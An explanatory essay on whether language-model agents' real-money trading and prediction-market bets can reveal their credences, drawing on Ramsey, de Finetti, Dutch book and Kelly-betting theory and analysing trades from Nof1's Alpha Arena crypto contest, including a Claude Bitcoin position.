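# Real-money trading and betting by language model agents as evidence of their credences

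## Why a bet might show what a model believes

Since 2025, researchers and companies have given language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accounts with real money. Some models trade contracts on cryptocurrencies and shares, and others bet on events in the news. The accounts record what each model bought, when, and at what price. Philosophers have used bets to measure human belief since the 1920s, so these records might also show what a model believes.

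Suppose a model pays 60 cents for a contract that will pay $1 if the US Federal Reserve lowers interest rates before the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a cut is p, the contract is worth p dollars on average, so someone who cares only about money gains by buying it when p is above 0.60. A person who bought it would probably think a cut more than 60% likely. Does the model think so too? Does it think anything about interest rates, or does it only produce text that another program turns into an order?

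A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For example, the philosopher Hájek says that a credence of ½ that a coin will land heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Observers cannot see a model's credence directly, but they can see its trades and its stated probability, which is the number it gives when asked how likely an event is. From a trade, they can work out an implied probability, which is the probability, or range of probabilities, that would make the trade reasonable under stated assumptions. In the interest-rate case, that range is everything above 0.60, assuming the buyer wants only money.

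### Measuring belief by bets

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti both wanted a way to put a number on one person's degree of belief. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently reached much the same idea as Ramsey and gave a full account of it in 1937.

Ramsey considered other ways to measure belief before he settled on bets, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. An instrument that measures belief from the body is conceivable, but no one has built one. Introspection also fails, because people often feel nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly. When Gillies cuts a slice of bread, for example, he is sure that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he has no particular feeling about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief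 is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Betting is a kind of action that can be measured in numbers, so he proposed to offer a person bets and find the lowest odds that the person would take. He was not worried that most people seldom gamble, since anyone who walks to the station, he wrote, is betting that a train will run.

De Finetti's version specifies the procedure more exactly. As Gillies describes it, a psychologist, Ms A, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that an event E will happen. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient. Ms A then chooses a stake S. Mr B pays her q × S, and she pays him S if E happens. With q = 0.6 and a stake of $1, he pays 60 cents for a chance at a dollar. But Ms A may also choose a negative stake, which makes Mr B the seller. With a stake of −$1, he collects 60 cents and owes a dollar if E happens.

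The method depends on Mr B naming q before he learns which side he will be on. If his credence is p, his expected gain is (p − q) × S. If he names a q below p, Ms A can make him sell for too little, and if he names one above p, she can make him buy for too much. Only q = p protects him from both. The stake also has to be small enough not to threaten his finances and large enough that he gives the bet some thought. De Finetti tried the scheme on his students, using Italian football matches as the events, and invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best.

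Unlike Mr B, a model trading on an exchange sees the price before it picks a side. If it pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1, this shows only that its credence is at least 60%, and only if the model is trading for the expected profit.

De Finetti, one of the two inventors of the betting method, came to prefer stated probabilities to bets, provided that the forecaster's reward depended on them. Late in life he wrote that betting strictly belongs to game theory, where players have opponents to think about, and he turned to "proper scoring rules". These reward a forecaster according to the stated probability and the outcome, so that an honest statement earns the best expected score.

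### The Dutch book

Bets can also test whether a person's credences follow the rules of probability. These rules require that every probability lie between 0 and 1, that an event that is certain to happen have probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events happening be the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of rain and no rain must therefore sum to 1.

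The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a bettor whose credences in a statement and its denial are both 0.51, so they add up to more than 1. She will pay what she considers a fair price of 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both bets collects $1.02 and pays out $1, because exactly one of them must win, so she loses two cents whatever happens. If her credences were both 0.49, she would also lose two cents, because the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 98 cents and collect $1.

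A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the bettor but together certain to lose, is a Dutch book. De Finetti called credences incoherent if they allow a Dutch book and coherent if they don't. Betting quotients that break the rules of probability always allow one, and quotients that obey the rules never do, at least for a finite number of bets. But an incoherent bettor won't necessarily suffer the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, and that she can always refuse to bet. The absence of a sure loss in a trading account is therefore weak evidence that the trader's credences were coherent.

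### What the models trade

The contract in the opening example is an event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A prediction market is a platform where people trade such contracts. A trader can buy "Yes" or "No", each at a price between 1 cent and 99 cents (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2026). Settlement is when the platform decides the outcome and pays the winners. The law firm Dechert, in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, gives a hypothetical contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall on New York on a given day. Someone who buys "Yes" at 75 cents gains 25 cents if it does and loses the 75 cents if it doesn't.

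Kalshi and Polymarket are the most important platforms here. On both, traders bet against each other rather than against a bookmaker who sets the odds. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes matching a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, who together put in $1. If both think the event is 60% likely, Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40 cents. This is why traders and journalists read the price as a probability.

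A contract's price gives only an approximate probability. At any moment, the cheapest Yes and the cheapest No on offer together cost more than $1, so a trader who bought both at those prices would be sure to lose money (a Dutch book). The excess over $1 is the spread. According to Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, the total can be as low as $1.01 or, in a thin market, above $1.50. Analysts usually take the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. If buyers offer 58 cents and sellers ask 62, the midpoint implies a probability of 60%, but a model that wants to buy at once pays 62 cents. Robinhood's *What are event contracts?* explains that traders who can find someone to trade with can also close a position before settlement, gaining or losing the difference between the entry and exit prices. A trader with no firm view of the event may therefore buy because they expect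 the price to rise.

Prediction-market trading on platforms registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Most of the money has little to do with policy or science. The magazine Asterisk (2026) put sports at about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% of Polymarket's. The same article, whose author runs an AI forecasting company, found that heavier trading was associated with more accurate prices in markets that lasted 90 days or longer, with no significant relationship in shorter ones. The price on a busy market is a forecast of varying quality that any trader, human or machine, can look up.

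Other models have traded perpetual futures, which are harder to interpret. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that gains or loses value with the price of an asset such as bitcoin. Traders go "long" if they expect the price to rise and "short" if they expect it to fall. Small regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Traders usually borrow to enlarge their positions. A trader who deposits $100 and borrows enough to hold a $1,000 long position in bitcoin gains $10, a tenth of the deposit, if the price rises 1%. A fall of about 10% would use up the deposit, and the exchange closes the position shortly before that point.

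A perpetual future never settles on a yes-or-no outcome, so its price is not a probability. A trader who goes long may think a rise more likely than a fall, but not necessarily. If the trader expects bitcoin either to gain 10% or to lose 5%, going long is profitable on average, before fees, whenever the chance of the gain exceeds one third. The position reflects the trader's view of both the sizes of the possible moves and their chances, so a reader cannot work out the chances from the trade alone.

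A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't trade unaided. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program puts prices, headlines and the account's balance into the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply that ends in an instruction, such as to buy 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents. The program reads the instruction, checks it against any limits, sends the order to the exchange and reports the result on the next turn. Everything around the model is called the scaffold, including the prompts, data feeds, tools, memory, rules on bet size and risk limits. Both the model and the scaffold shape the orders that reach the market, and the trading record doesn't show how much each contributed.

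### Has the model credences, and are they any good?

A model's trades can be evidence about whether it has credences at all, whether those credences are coherent, and whether they are accurate. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

Whether a model has credences depends partly on how bets relate to credences. On a common reading of de Finetti, having a credence of 0.6 means being disposed to bet at 60 cents, which would make the question almost trivial. A ten-line script that buys every contract priced below 60 cents would have a credence of about 0.6 in everything, including both sides of the same question. A bookmaker could empty its account by repeatedly selling it Yes at 52 cents and No at 50, since only one of the two pays out a dollar. Few people would say that the script believed anything. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist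 philosophy of probability*, argues that this reading is wrong. De Finetti described probabilities as opinions that an observer can't see directly and tests through decisions, and he worried that the presence of a bookmaker might lead people to hide them. That worry makes no sense if the bet defines the opinion. If Berkovitz is right, a bet is a way of measuring a credence, and the measurement can be wrong or there may be no credence to measure. Evidence for credences in a model would then have to show a fairly stable state that guides what it does across different bets and wordings, which a single purchase at 60 cents can't do.

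Coherence is easier to test, because nobody has to wait for the outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes applying de Finetti's theorem to language models. A tester asks a model for the probabilities of several logically related events, then computes the largest profit that an opponent could lock in per dollar of total stakes. This profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It is one cent for the bettor who assigns 0.51 to each side. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), whom Andrews cites, found systematic incoherence in the probability judgments of several families of models.

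The test assumes that all the answers come from one agent. But a model can answer as a weather forecaster in one conversation and as a bond trader in the next. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles. The issue hardly comes up for human bettors, but it leaves open whether a model has a single set of credences to test.

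Credences can be coherent without being sensible, as when someone gives a 90% chance to snow in Rome next July and 10% to no snow. Checking accuracy requires many outcomes, because an event with a true probability of 60% fails to happen four times in ten. Forecasters check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events that a forecaster put at 60%, about 60% should happen. Forecasters also use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A program that copied the market's price could do well on both measures without forming its own estimate.

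### Why not simply ask the model?

Asking a model for a probability is much cheaper than opening a trading account for it, but the answer might have no bearing on anything else the model does. Language models learn from enormous amounts of writing in which "a 70% chance" is a common phrase, so a model could produce the number because such numbers tend to follow such questions. Ramsey preferred bets to feelings as a measure of belief because he wanted to know what a belief leads a person to do, and that reason applies here too.

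A model's trades can be compared with the probabilities it states. Both begin as text, but the scaffold turns an order into a trade, with a price that someone else had to agree to and an outcome that arrives later. Suppose that a model puts an event at 70% and then declines to buy the contract at 60 cents, even though it has the cash, no rule forbids the trade and it has nothing better to buy. That would be a reason to doubt that the 70% was guiding its decisions.

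## What the direction and size of a trade imply

Suppose the highest bid for a Yes contract is 58 cents, the lowest asking price is 60 cents, and the exchange charges 2 cents per contract on each trade. A model that buys Yes immediately pays 62 cents in total, so the purchase makes sense only if its credence in the event, p, is above 0.62.

A model that doubts the event can buy No instead. A Yes and a No together pay exactly $1, so anyone offering to buy Yes for 58 cents is in effect offering to sell No for 42 cents. The fee brings the cost to 44 cents. No pays out with probability 1 − p, so buying it is profitable on average only if 1 − p is above 0.44, which means p is below 0.56. A model whose credence is between 0.56 and 0.62 expects to lose money on either contract and should buy neither.

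The direction of a trade gives a range for the credence, whose width depends on the price. A model that pays 97 cents for Yes, fee included, must be almost certain of the event, while one that pays 7 cents could have nearly any credence. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) bases a theory of market prices on the same rule, that each trader buys a contract if their probability is above the price and the opposite contract if it is below.

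### When the price rule fails

The rule assumes that the trader wants the highest average profit, will hold the contract until settlement, understands its terms, and has no other reason to trade.

The first assumption is stronger than necessary for interpreting the direction of a trade. Manski notes that a cautious trader picks the same side as one who cares only about average profit, but may bet less. So caution can explain a small bet, but not why a trader would pay 62 cents for a contract they think has a 55% chance of paying out. A taste for gambling could explain such a purchase. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, observe that traders who enjoy risk may start buying at a different price from everyone else, and that some people trade because they want some "action". A language model presumably gets no thrill from betting, but being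 called a trader in a prompt and asked for a decision every few minutes might also lead it to trade without an edge.

A plan to resell is a bigger problem. Suppose the model plans to sell its Yes contract next week and will pay another 2-cent fee when it does. Buying at a total cost of 62 cents then makes sense if the model expects to sell for more than 64 cents, whatever it thinks of the event. It could put the event at 50% and still buy because it expects a headline to lead other traders to bid up the price. But if the model expects next week's price to be a fair estimate of the event's probability, its best guess of that price is its own current credence, so the plan to resell makes no difference apart from fees.

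In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. The prompt described profiting either by betting on outcomes and holding to settlement, or by trading on price movements and selling early. On Kalshi, each model closed between 51% and 83% of its positions early. A model that sold early may have changed its mind after buying rather than planned the sale from the start. Still, without some evidence of what the model intended, the price it paid can't be read as a limit on its credence.

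A model that misreads a contract can make a trade that suggests the opposite of what it believes. A model that expects exactly 8 inches of snow and buys Yes on "more than 8 inches" has bet against its own forecast. Zhang and colleagues' suggested procedure has the model check which side wins under which conditions, to prevent such errors.

A model that makes no trade may have a credence between 0.56 and 0.62, or it may have run out of cash, preferred other bets, or never considered the contract. In *Prediction Arena*, the exchange frequently rejected the models' orders because nobody was willing to trade at the requested price. An observer who saw only completed trades would wrongly conclude that those models had not wanted to bet.

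### From the size of a bet to a probability

A model with $10,000 could spend $60 or $6,000 on Yes contracts at 60 cents each. Whether the larger bet indicates a stronger belief depends on what the model is trying to achieve. The traders in Manski's theory care only about average profit, so they stake everything they have as soon as their probability exceeds the price. At 60 cents, a trader with a credence of 0.61 bets as much as one with the same budget and a credence of 0.99. If a model literally followed an instruction to maximise expected profit, the size of its bets would not indicate the strength of its beliefs.

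Few sensible bettors behave like this, because a run of all-or-nothing bets almost certainly ends in ruin. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results before anyone else, over a private wire that sometimes garbles them. Betting everything on each message gives the gambler the highest average wealth, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and one garbled result wipes them out. Kelly asked what fixed share of their money the gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run.

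For an event contract, let q be the price, p the bettor's probability, and f the share of their money that they stake. Each dollar staked buys 1/q contracts. If the event happens, the bet multiplies their money by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and if it doesn't, by 1 − f. Over many bets these factors multiply, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

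This is highest where its slope with respect to f is zero, which happens when

p(1 − q)/(q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

and solving for f gives the Kelly bet:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

The top of the fraction is the edge, the difference between the bettor's probability and the price. The bottom is the largest edge anyone could have at that price. At 60 cents the largest possible edge is 40 points, so a bettor with a credence of 0.70 has an edge of 10 points and stakes a quarter of their money. (Fees are left out here. To include them, q would be the price plus the fee.)

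Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet, because it can lead to large losses along the way and because their probabilities may be wrong. An agent built by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, uses a quarter for the second reason. If k is the fraction, the bettor stakes f = k(p − q)/(1 − q), and an observer who knows k can work backwards:

p = q + (f/k)(1 − q)

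Suppose that a model stakes 10% of its account on Yes at 60 cents. The implied probability depends heavily on k.

| Fraction of the Kelly bet | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| Full Kelly (k = 1) | 0.64 |
| Half Kelly (k = 0.5) | 0.68 |
| Quarter Kelly (k = 0.25) | 0.76 |
| One-tenth Kelly (k = 0.1) | 1.00 |

A single bet can't separate belief from caution, because the same bet could come from a bold bettor who sees a slight edge or a very cautious one who is certain. An agent like that of Wang and colleagues is an exception, because ordinary code sets the bet from the model's stated probability. We then know how cautiously the agent bets and can work back from the bet to a probability, but unless a limit reduced the bet, the result is just the probability the model stated.

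A bettor also may not follow any version of Kelly's rule. The rule suits someone who reinvests their winnings over a long series of bets. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. A model trading in a contest that ends on a fixed date is somewhere between the two cases, particularly if only the final ranking matters.

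Kelly bettors also sometimes break the price rule. Suppose that an exchange sells contracts on three ranges for tomorrow's highest temperature, at 40, 35 and 35 cents, and that a model gives the ranges probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The prices add up to $1.10, so buying all three would lose money. By Kelly's method, the model should stake 44% of its money on the first range and 16% on the second. It pays 35 cents for a contract to which it gives only a 30% chance of paying out because that contract insures it against one of the cases where the larger bet loses. An observer who saw only the second purchase would wrongly infer a credence above 0.35.

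### What many bets could identify

More bets don't automatically solve the problem. If a model bets on a hundred different events, an observer has a hundred stakes from which to work out a hundred credences and the fraction k, so there is always one more unknown than there are stakes. The observer has to make a further assumption to work out the credences.

One way to work out both p and k is to compare the same model's stakes on the same event at two different prices, while its credence stays the same. A 10% stake at 60 cents could come from a full-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.64 or a quarter-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.76. If the price rises to 70 cents, the first should switch sides and put about 9% of their money on No, while the second should still buy Yes, but with a stake of 5%.

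In a live market, though, prices usually move because of news, and the news may change the model's credence too. A tester can avoid this more easily with a language model than with a person, by running the model many times with the same information and changing only the quoted price. The tester then looks for the price at which the model stops buying Yes. This is close to de Finetti's method, in which Mr B had to name a single price at which he would take either side.

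Even this experiment can't show why a model bets less than the full Kelly amount. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that staking a fraction k of Kelly is exactly the same as staking full Kelly on a probability of

k × p + (1 − k) × q

which is an average of the bettor's own probability and the market price. With p = 0.76, q = 0.60 and k = 0.25, the average is 0.64. So the quarter-Kelly bettor could be someone who believes 0.76 and bets cautiously. They could equally be someone who started at 0.76, saw the price, gave the market three times as much weight as their own view, and now bets boldly on 0.64. The two would place identical bets at every price. But their credences at the moment of betting are different, and only the second bettor has let the market change their mind.

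Treating a trader's caution as a single number k is a reasonable approximation when the trader disagrees moderately with the market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated how much traders with different attitudes to risk would buy. Under most of these attitudes, purchases rose roughly in proportion to the edge, as they do under fractional Kelly, provided that the trader's probability was within about 10 to 20 points of the price. The main exception was the trader who doesn't mind risk at all and always bets everything.

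Outcomes can provide the missing information too, if the observer assumes that the model's credences are accurate on average. Suppose a model makes several hundred bets, each of 10% of its account at 60 cents, and wins 76% of them. If its credences are accurate, it has been betting a quarter of the Kelly stake. But the same results could come from a full-Kelly bettor whose credence in every event was 0.64, which was too low. Researchers who infer k this way can't use the credences they get to test whether the model is accurate, because they have already assumed that it is.

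### How a cap hides belief

Developers often limit how much an agent can put into one market. In *Prediction Arena*, the limit was 15% of the account, measured by what the model had paid for its position. At a price of 60 cents, a full-Kelly bettor wants to stake exactly 15% when its credence is 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.66. At any higher credence the limit holds the stake at 15%, so a full-Kelly model that is 67% sure places the same bet as one that is 99% sure.

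The threshold credence at which the limit takes effect depends on both the price and the bettor's caution. For a quarter-Kelly bettor at 60 cents, it is 0.84. For a full-Kelly bettor, it is 0.32 at 20 cents and 0.915 at 90 cents. If k is known, a bet at the limit shows that the credence is at least this threshold, but not how far above it. An analyst who treated every such bet as a freely chosen 15% would underestimate the model's confidence.

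Zhang and colleagues recognise that the limit might prevent a model from acting on strong beliefs. Their example is a model that correctly assigns a 90% chance to a contract priced at 60 cents. The full Kelly bet on that contract is 75% of the account, which is five times the limit. Even a quarter-Kelly bettor would stake almost 19%. They kept the limit because without it a model might lose everything on a single trade and be unable to bet for the rest of the test.

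A limited supply of contracts can have the same effect. If a model orders a thousand Yes contracts at 60 cents and only two hundred are for sale at that price, the completed purchase is only a fifth of the order. A record of orders would therefore be more useful than a record of completed trades. A model can also build up a position over several purchases, so the relevant stake is the total, not the last purchase.

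### A Bitcoin trade by Claude

A trade in perpetual futures implies no probability by itself, but if the trader sets in advance the prices at which it will take a profit or accept a loss, the trade becomes a bet on which price the market reaches first. Nof1, a company that studies AI in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, which Nof1 published in October 2025, includes enough detail about one trade with both prices set in advance to work out the odds.

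On October 19, 2025, one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per coin. Its account was then worth about $10,259. The order included a "confidence" of 0.72, a target of $111,000, at which the program would sell at a profit, and a stop of $106,361, at which it would sell at a loss. Nof1 published no implied probability for the trade, so the probabilities that follow are calculated from these figures.

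Reaching the target would earn $2,974 per bitcoin, or $1,844 on the whole position. Hitting the stop would cost $1,665 per bitcoin, or $1,032 on the whole position. If p is the chance that the price reaches the target first, the trade breaks even before fees when p × 2,974 = (1 − p) × 1,665, which gives a p of about 36%. A price with no tendency to rise or fall would also have about a 36% chance of reaching the target first. That chance is below half because the target is further away than the stop. If fees for buying and selling together cost 0.1% of the position, the break-even chance would rise to about 38%.

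The direction of the trade implies only that Claude gave the target more than a 36% chance, if it had a credence about the matter at all. We can also account for the size by using the Kelly formula with the break-even chance in place of the price. The possible loss of $1,032 was about 10% of the account, which implies a probability of 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.64, or about 42%, at full Kelly and about 62% at quarter Kelly.

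Neither figure matches the stated confidence of 0.72. If 0.72 was Claude's probability of reaching the target first, the full Kelly bet would have put 56% of the account at risk. Claude risked only about 18% of that amount, which would be cautious but not absurd. However, Nof1 describes confidence only as a score between 0 and 1, so it could be the probability of reaching the target, the probability of making any profit, or a general rating of how good the trade looked.

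Claude's later responses suggest that the score wasn't an up-to-date probability of success. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and each time Claude kept the position. At the last decision, the price was $110,857.50, which was $142.50 below the target. A price with no tendency to rise or fall would have had about a 97% chance of reaching the target before the stop, but Claude still reported a confidence of 0.72. The prompt listed the original score beside the position, so Claude may have copied it.

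Claude doesn't derive the size of the trade from a probability in its written reasoning either. It proposes to put up 40% of the $8,309 in available cash and borrow enough for a position 20 times as large as that stake, which comes to about $66,500, or 0.62 bitcoin at the price in the prompt. The stop is about 1.5% below that price, which accounts for the $997 that Claude lists as its risk. These proportions look like rules of thumb taken from writing about trading. A model could choose a sensible size this way without a definite view of the odds.

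Nof1 says it had changed the prompt to tie position size to the model's confidence. The published account data include two other positions that Claude held around the same time, in the cryptocurrencies XRP and ether, which can be used to check whether one Kelly fraction fits all three. The post doesn't give the account's value when Claude opened these two positions, so the table assumes $10,000 for XRP and $12,000 for ether. It again treats confidence as the probability of reaching the target first.

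| Position | Stated confidence | Break-even chance | Fraction of Kelly staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRP | 0.62 | 24% | about 12% |
| Bitcoin | 0.72 | 36% | about 18% |
| Ether | 0.68 | 38% | about 6% |

The fractions differ by a factor of three. A Kelly bettor with similar positions already open would bet less on the next one, and Claude also had less cash left when it bought ether. That might explain the last row, but it doesn't explain why Claude staked a larger fraction on Bitcoin than on XRP, even though it already held XRP when it bought Bitcoin. Three positions are too few to settle whether the score works as a probability, but they show how a longer record could be used to test this.

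The 42% estimate for Bitcoin at full Kelly is probably too low, because Claude also held XRP. Claude planned to close the XRP position if Bitcoin fell below $105,000, so it evidently expected the two to fall together. Someone who already stands to lose money when Bitcoin falls should require a higher probability of success before buying Bitcoin. The calculation also leaves out Claude's third condition for exiting the Bitcoin trade, a drop in an indicator of recent price momentum.

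The price reached the target, and the program sold at a profit. This is weak evidence about which estimate of Claude's credence was more accurate. It is weak evidence even about the odds, since a win is only 1.7 times as likely with a 72% chance as with a 42% chance.

### Objections to measuring belief by bets

Even with an unlimited supply of bets, some statisticians and philosophers doubt that betting can measure belief.

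A bet depends on how much the bettor values money as well as on what they believe. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). One method they analysed uses promissory notes, which are in effect event contracts. If every extra dollar is worth the same to a person, the probability this method produces equals their credence. If extra dollars matter less as the person gets richer, the two agree only in the limit as the payoffs shrink towards zero, and only if the person has no other stake in the event.

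A trader's other stakes can greatly affect what a trade implies about their credence. Suppose a homeowner on the Florida coast can buy a contract that pays $1 if a hurricane hits their town. Because they would need money for repairs, a dollar is worth twice as much to them after a hurricane as it is otherwise. They should be willing to pay 10 cents for the contract as insurance, even if they put the chance of a hurricane at only 6%. Someone who applied the price rule would wrongly conclude that they thought a hurricane was more than 10% likely.

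De Finetti's answer was to keep the stakes small, which works fairly well for the direction of a bet. It helps less with size, because how much a bettor stakes depends heavily on their attitude to risk. To avoid this problem, a tester can instead ask whether the person would rather win a prize if the event happens or win the same prize with a known chance, such as 60%. Since the prize is the same, its value to the person cancels out, and the chance at which they have no preference is their credence. Kadane and Winkler found that this method works whatever the person's attitude to risk, but it too fails if they have another stake in the event. Exchanges don't offer such choices, although a researcher could easily present them to a model.

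A language model has no house to insure, which removes the most obvious outside stakes. But it may hold related positions, as Claude did, and its training might make it reluctant to bet on a war or an assassination at any price. It is also unclear how much a model values money, if at all. A person's attitude to risk is at least partly a lasting trait, but a model's might change with a sentence in the prompt, so a Kelly fraction estimated from one experiment might not apply to the next.

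Other philosophers doubt that credences are dispositions to bet. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described an imaginary Zen monk who has beliefs of various strengths but no preferences about how things turn out. He has no reason to accept or refuse any bet, yet he seems to have credences. If he does, credences can exist without any disposition to bet, and a model that never trades might still have them.

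The monk is a serious problem for anyone who defines credence as a disposition to bet. He is less of a problem if bets are only a way of measuring credences, as Berkovitz thinks de Finetti intended, because a measure that fails for the monk can still work for agents that, unlike him, want something. The models in these experiments are at least instructed to make money, but an instruction isn't a preference. If a model follows its instructions only loosely, its bets will be an unreliable guide to its credences.

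A further objection is that betting on something can change how likely it is. A student might think they have a 70% chance of passing an exam, but a 90% chance if they bet on it, because they would then study harder. The price they would pay for a bet on passing reflects the 90%. Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss cases like this in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, and argue that a person's credence in a claim can differ from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it, given that they have the chance to bet.

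A model that bets a few hundred dollars on tomorrow's temperature won't affect the weather, and Zhang and colleagues say that their models' positions were too small to move market prices materially. But an offer to trade can itself give the model information. If a model thinks a contract is worth 70 cents and finds someone willing to sell it a thousand of them at 60, the seller may know something the model doesn't. A sensible bettor might therefore lower its credence before buying. The trade would then reflect the model's credence after seeing the offer, which might be quite different from its credence beforehand.

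## Language models trading crypto and stocks

Claude's Bitcoin trade was one of several hundred in the first season of Alpha Arena, a public contest that Nof1 runs with real money. The season lasted from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Each started with $10,000 and traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. They traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange whose public records let anyone check that a trade took place.

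Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account, but no news. All six models had the same instructions, to make as much profit as possible. A model could open a long or short position, hold what it had, or close a position. To open one, it had to give the size, the leverage (the size of the position divided by the money the model put up for it), a short justification, a confidence score, and an exit plan like the one for Claude's Bitcoin trade.

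Nof1 gave the models no tools and no record of their past decisions, apart from the list of open positions in the prompt. The models also couldn't add to a position or sell part of one. A model that became less sure of a trade could only keep the whole position or close it, so a decision to hold is compatible with a wide range of credences.

### The first season's results

Only Qwen and DeepSeek made money. Reports of the other four models' final balances differ. The first column below is calculated from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The second lists the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared when the season ended, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

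| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first column is probably the better one, because its percentages match those in a much later account, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). By these figures, Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%, while Claude lost 31%, Grok 45%, Gemini 57% and GPT-5 63%. Together the six lost 28% of their money.

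On October 27, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had about doubled their money. Around that time, for *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often as the models. It did as well as the leading model in about 10% of runs. Then the market turned, and by the end Ross found that none of the six models had done better than random trading. The final balances therefore provide very little evidence about whether the models had accurate views on cryptocurrency prices.

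### Differences that lasted from run to run

How the models traded is more informative than how much they made. Nof1 ran several trials before the season and saw many of the same differences between the models each time. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini went short much more often than the others, and Claude hardly ever did. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Gemini traded most often. During the season, it made 238 trades and Claude made 38, according to Protos. Azhang described these consistent biases as something like an investing "personality".

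The models also differed in stated confidence, with Qwen routinely giving the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 saw no apparent connection between these scores and how well the models traded, but it reached that view before the season ended. Qwen finished first and GPT-5 last. A random ranking of six models would produce that match one time in 30, which isn't rare enough to mean much when nobody predicted it.

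Qwen reported more confidence than GPT-5 and bet more, but these are not independent signs of stronger belief, because Nof1's prompt tied position size to confidence. Nof1 also set every model except Qwen to reason at the highest available setting before answering. Qwen's high confidence scores might come from skipping this step, in which the other models might have found reasons for doubt.

The scores don't look like well-calibrated probabilities of success either. According to Protos, all six models made money on between 25% and 30% of their trades. The lowest of the three confidence scores that Nof1 published for Claude was 0.62. If each of Claude's 38 trades had a 62% chance of making money, about 24 should have been profitable, but the win rate implies only 10 or 11. The other 35 scores may have been lower, and cryptocurrencies tend to fall together, so the trades were not 38 independent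 tests. Still, the gap is large, so either Claude was badly overconfident or the score wasn't a probability of success.

A model can trade well despite a low win rate, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Qwen, for example, finished ahead with a win rate in the same range. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that nobody has yet tested whether poorly calibrated confidence costs models money by leading them to bet the wrong amounts.

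### Beliefs about prices or habits of trading?

Claude's reluctance to go short could reflect a belief that cryptocurrencies usually rise, or a habit of placing certain orders whatever the prospects. Ross leans towards habit, and suspects that the trading styles reflect only "token bias", a model's tendency to favour some words over others when it writes. A model slightly more inclined to write "buy" than "sell" would seem to expect prices to rise, whether or not it did.

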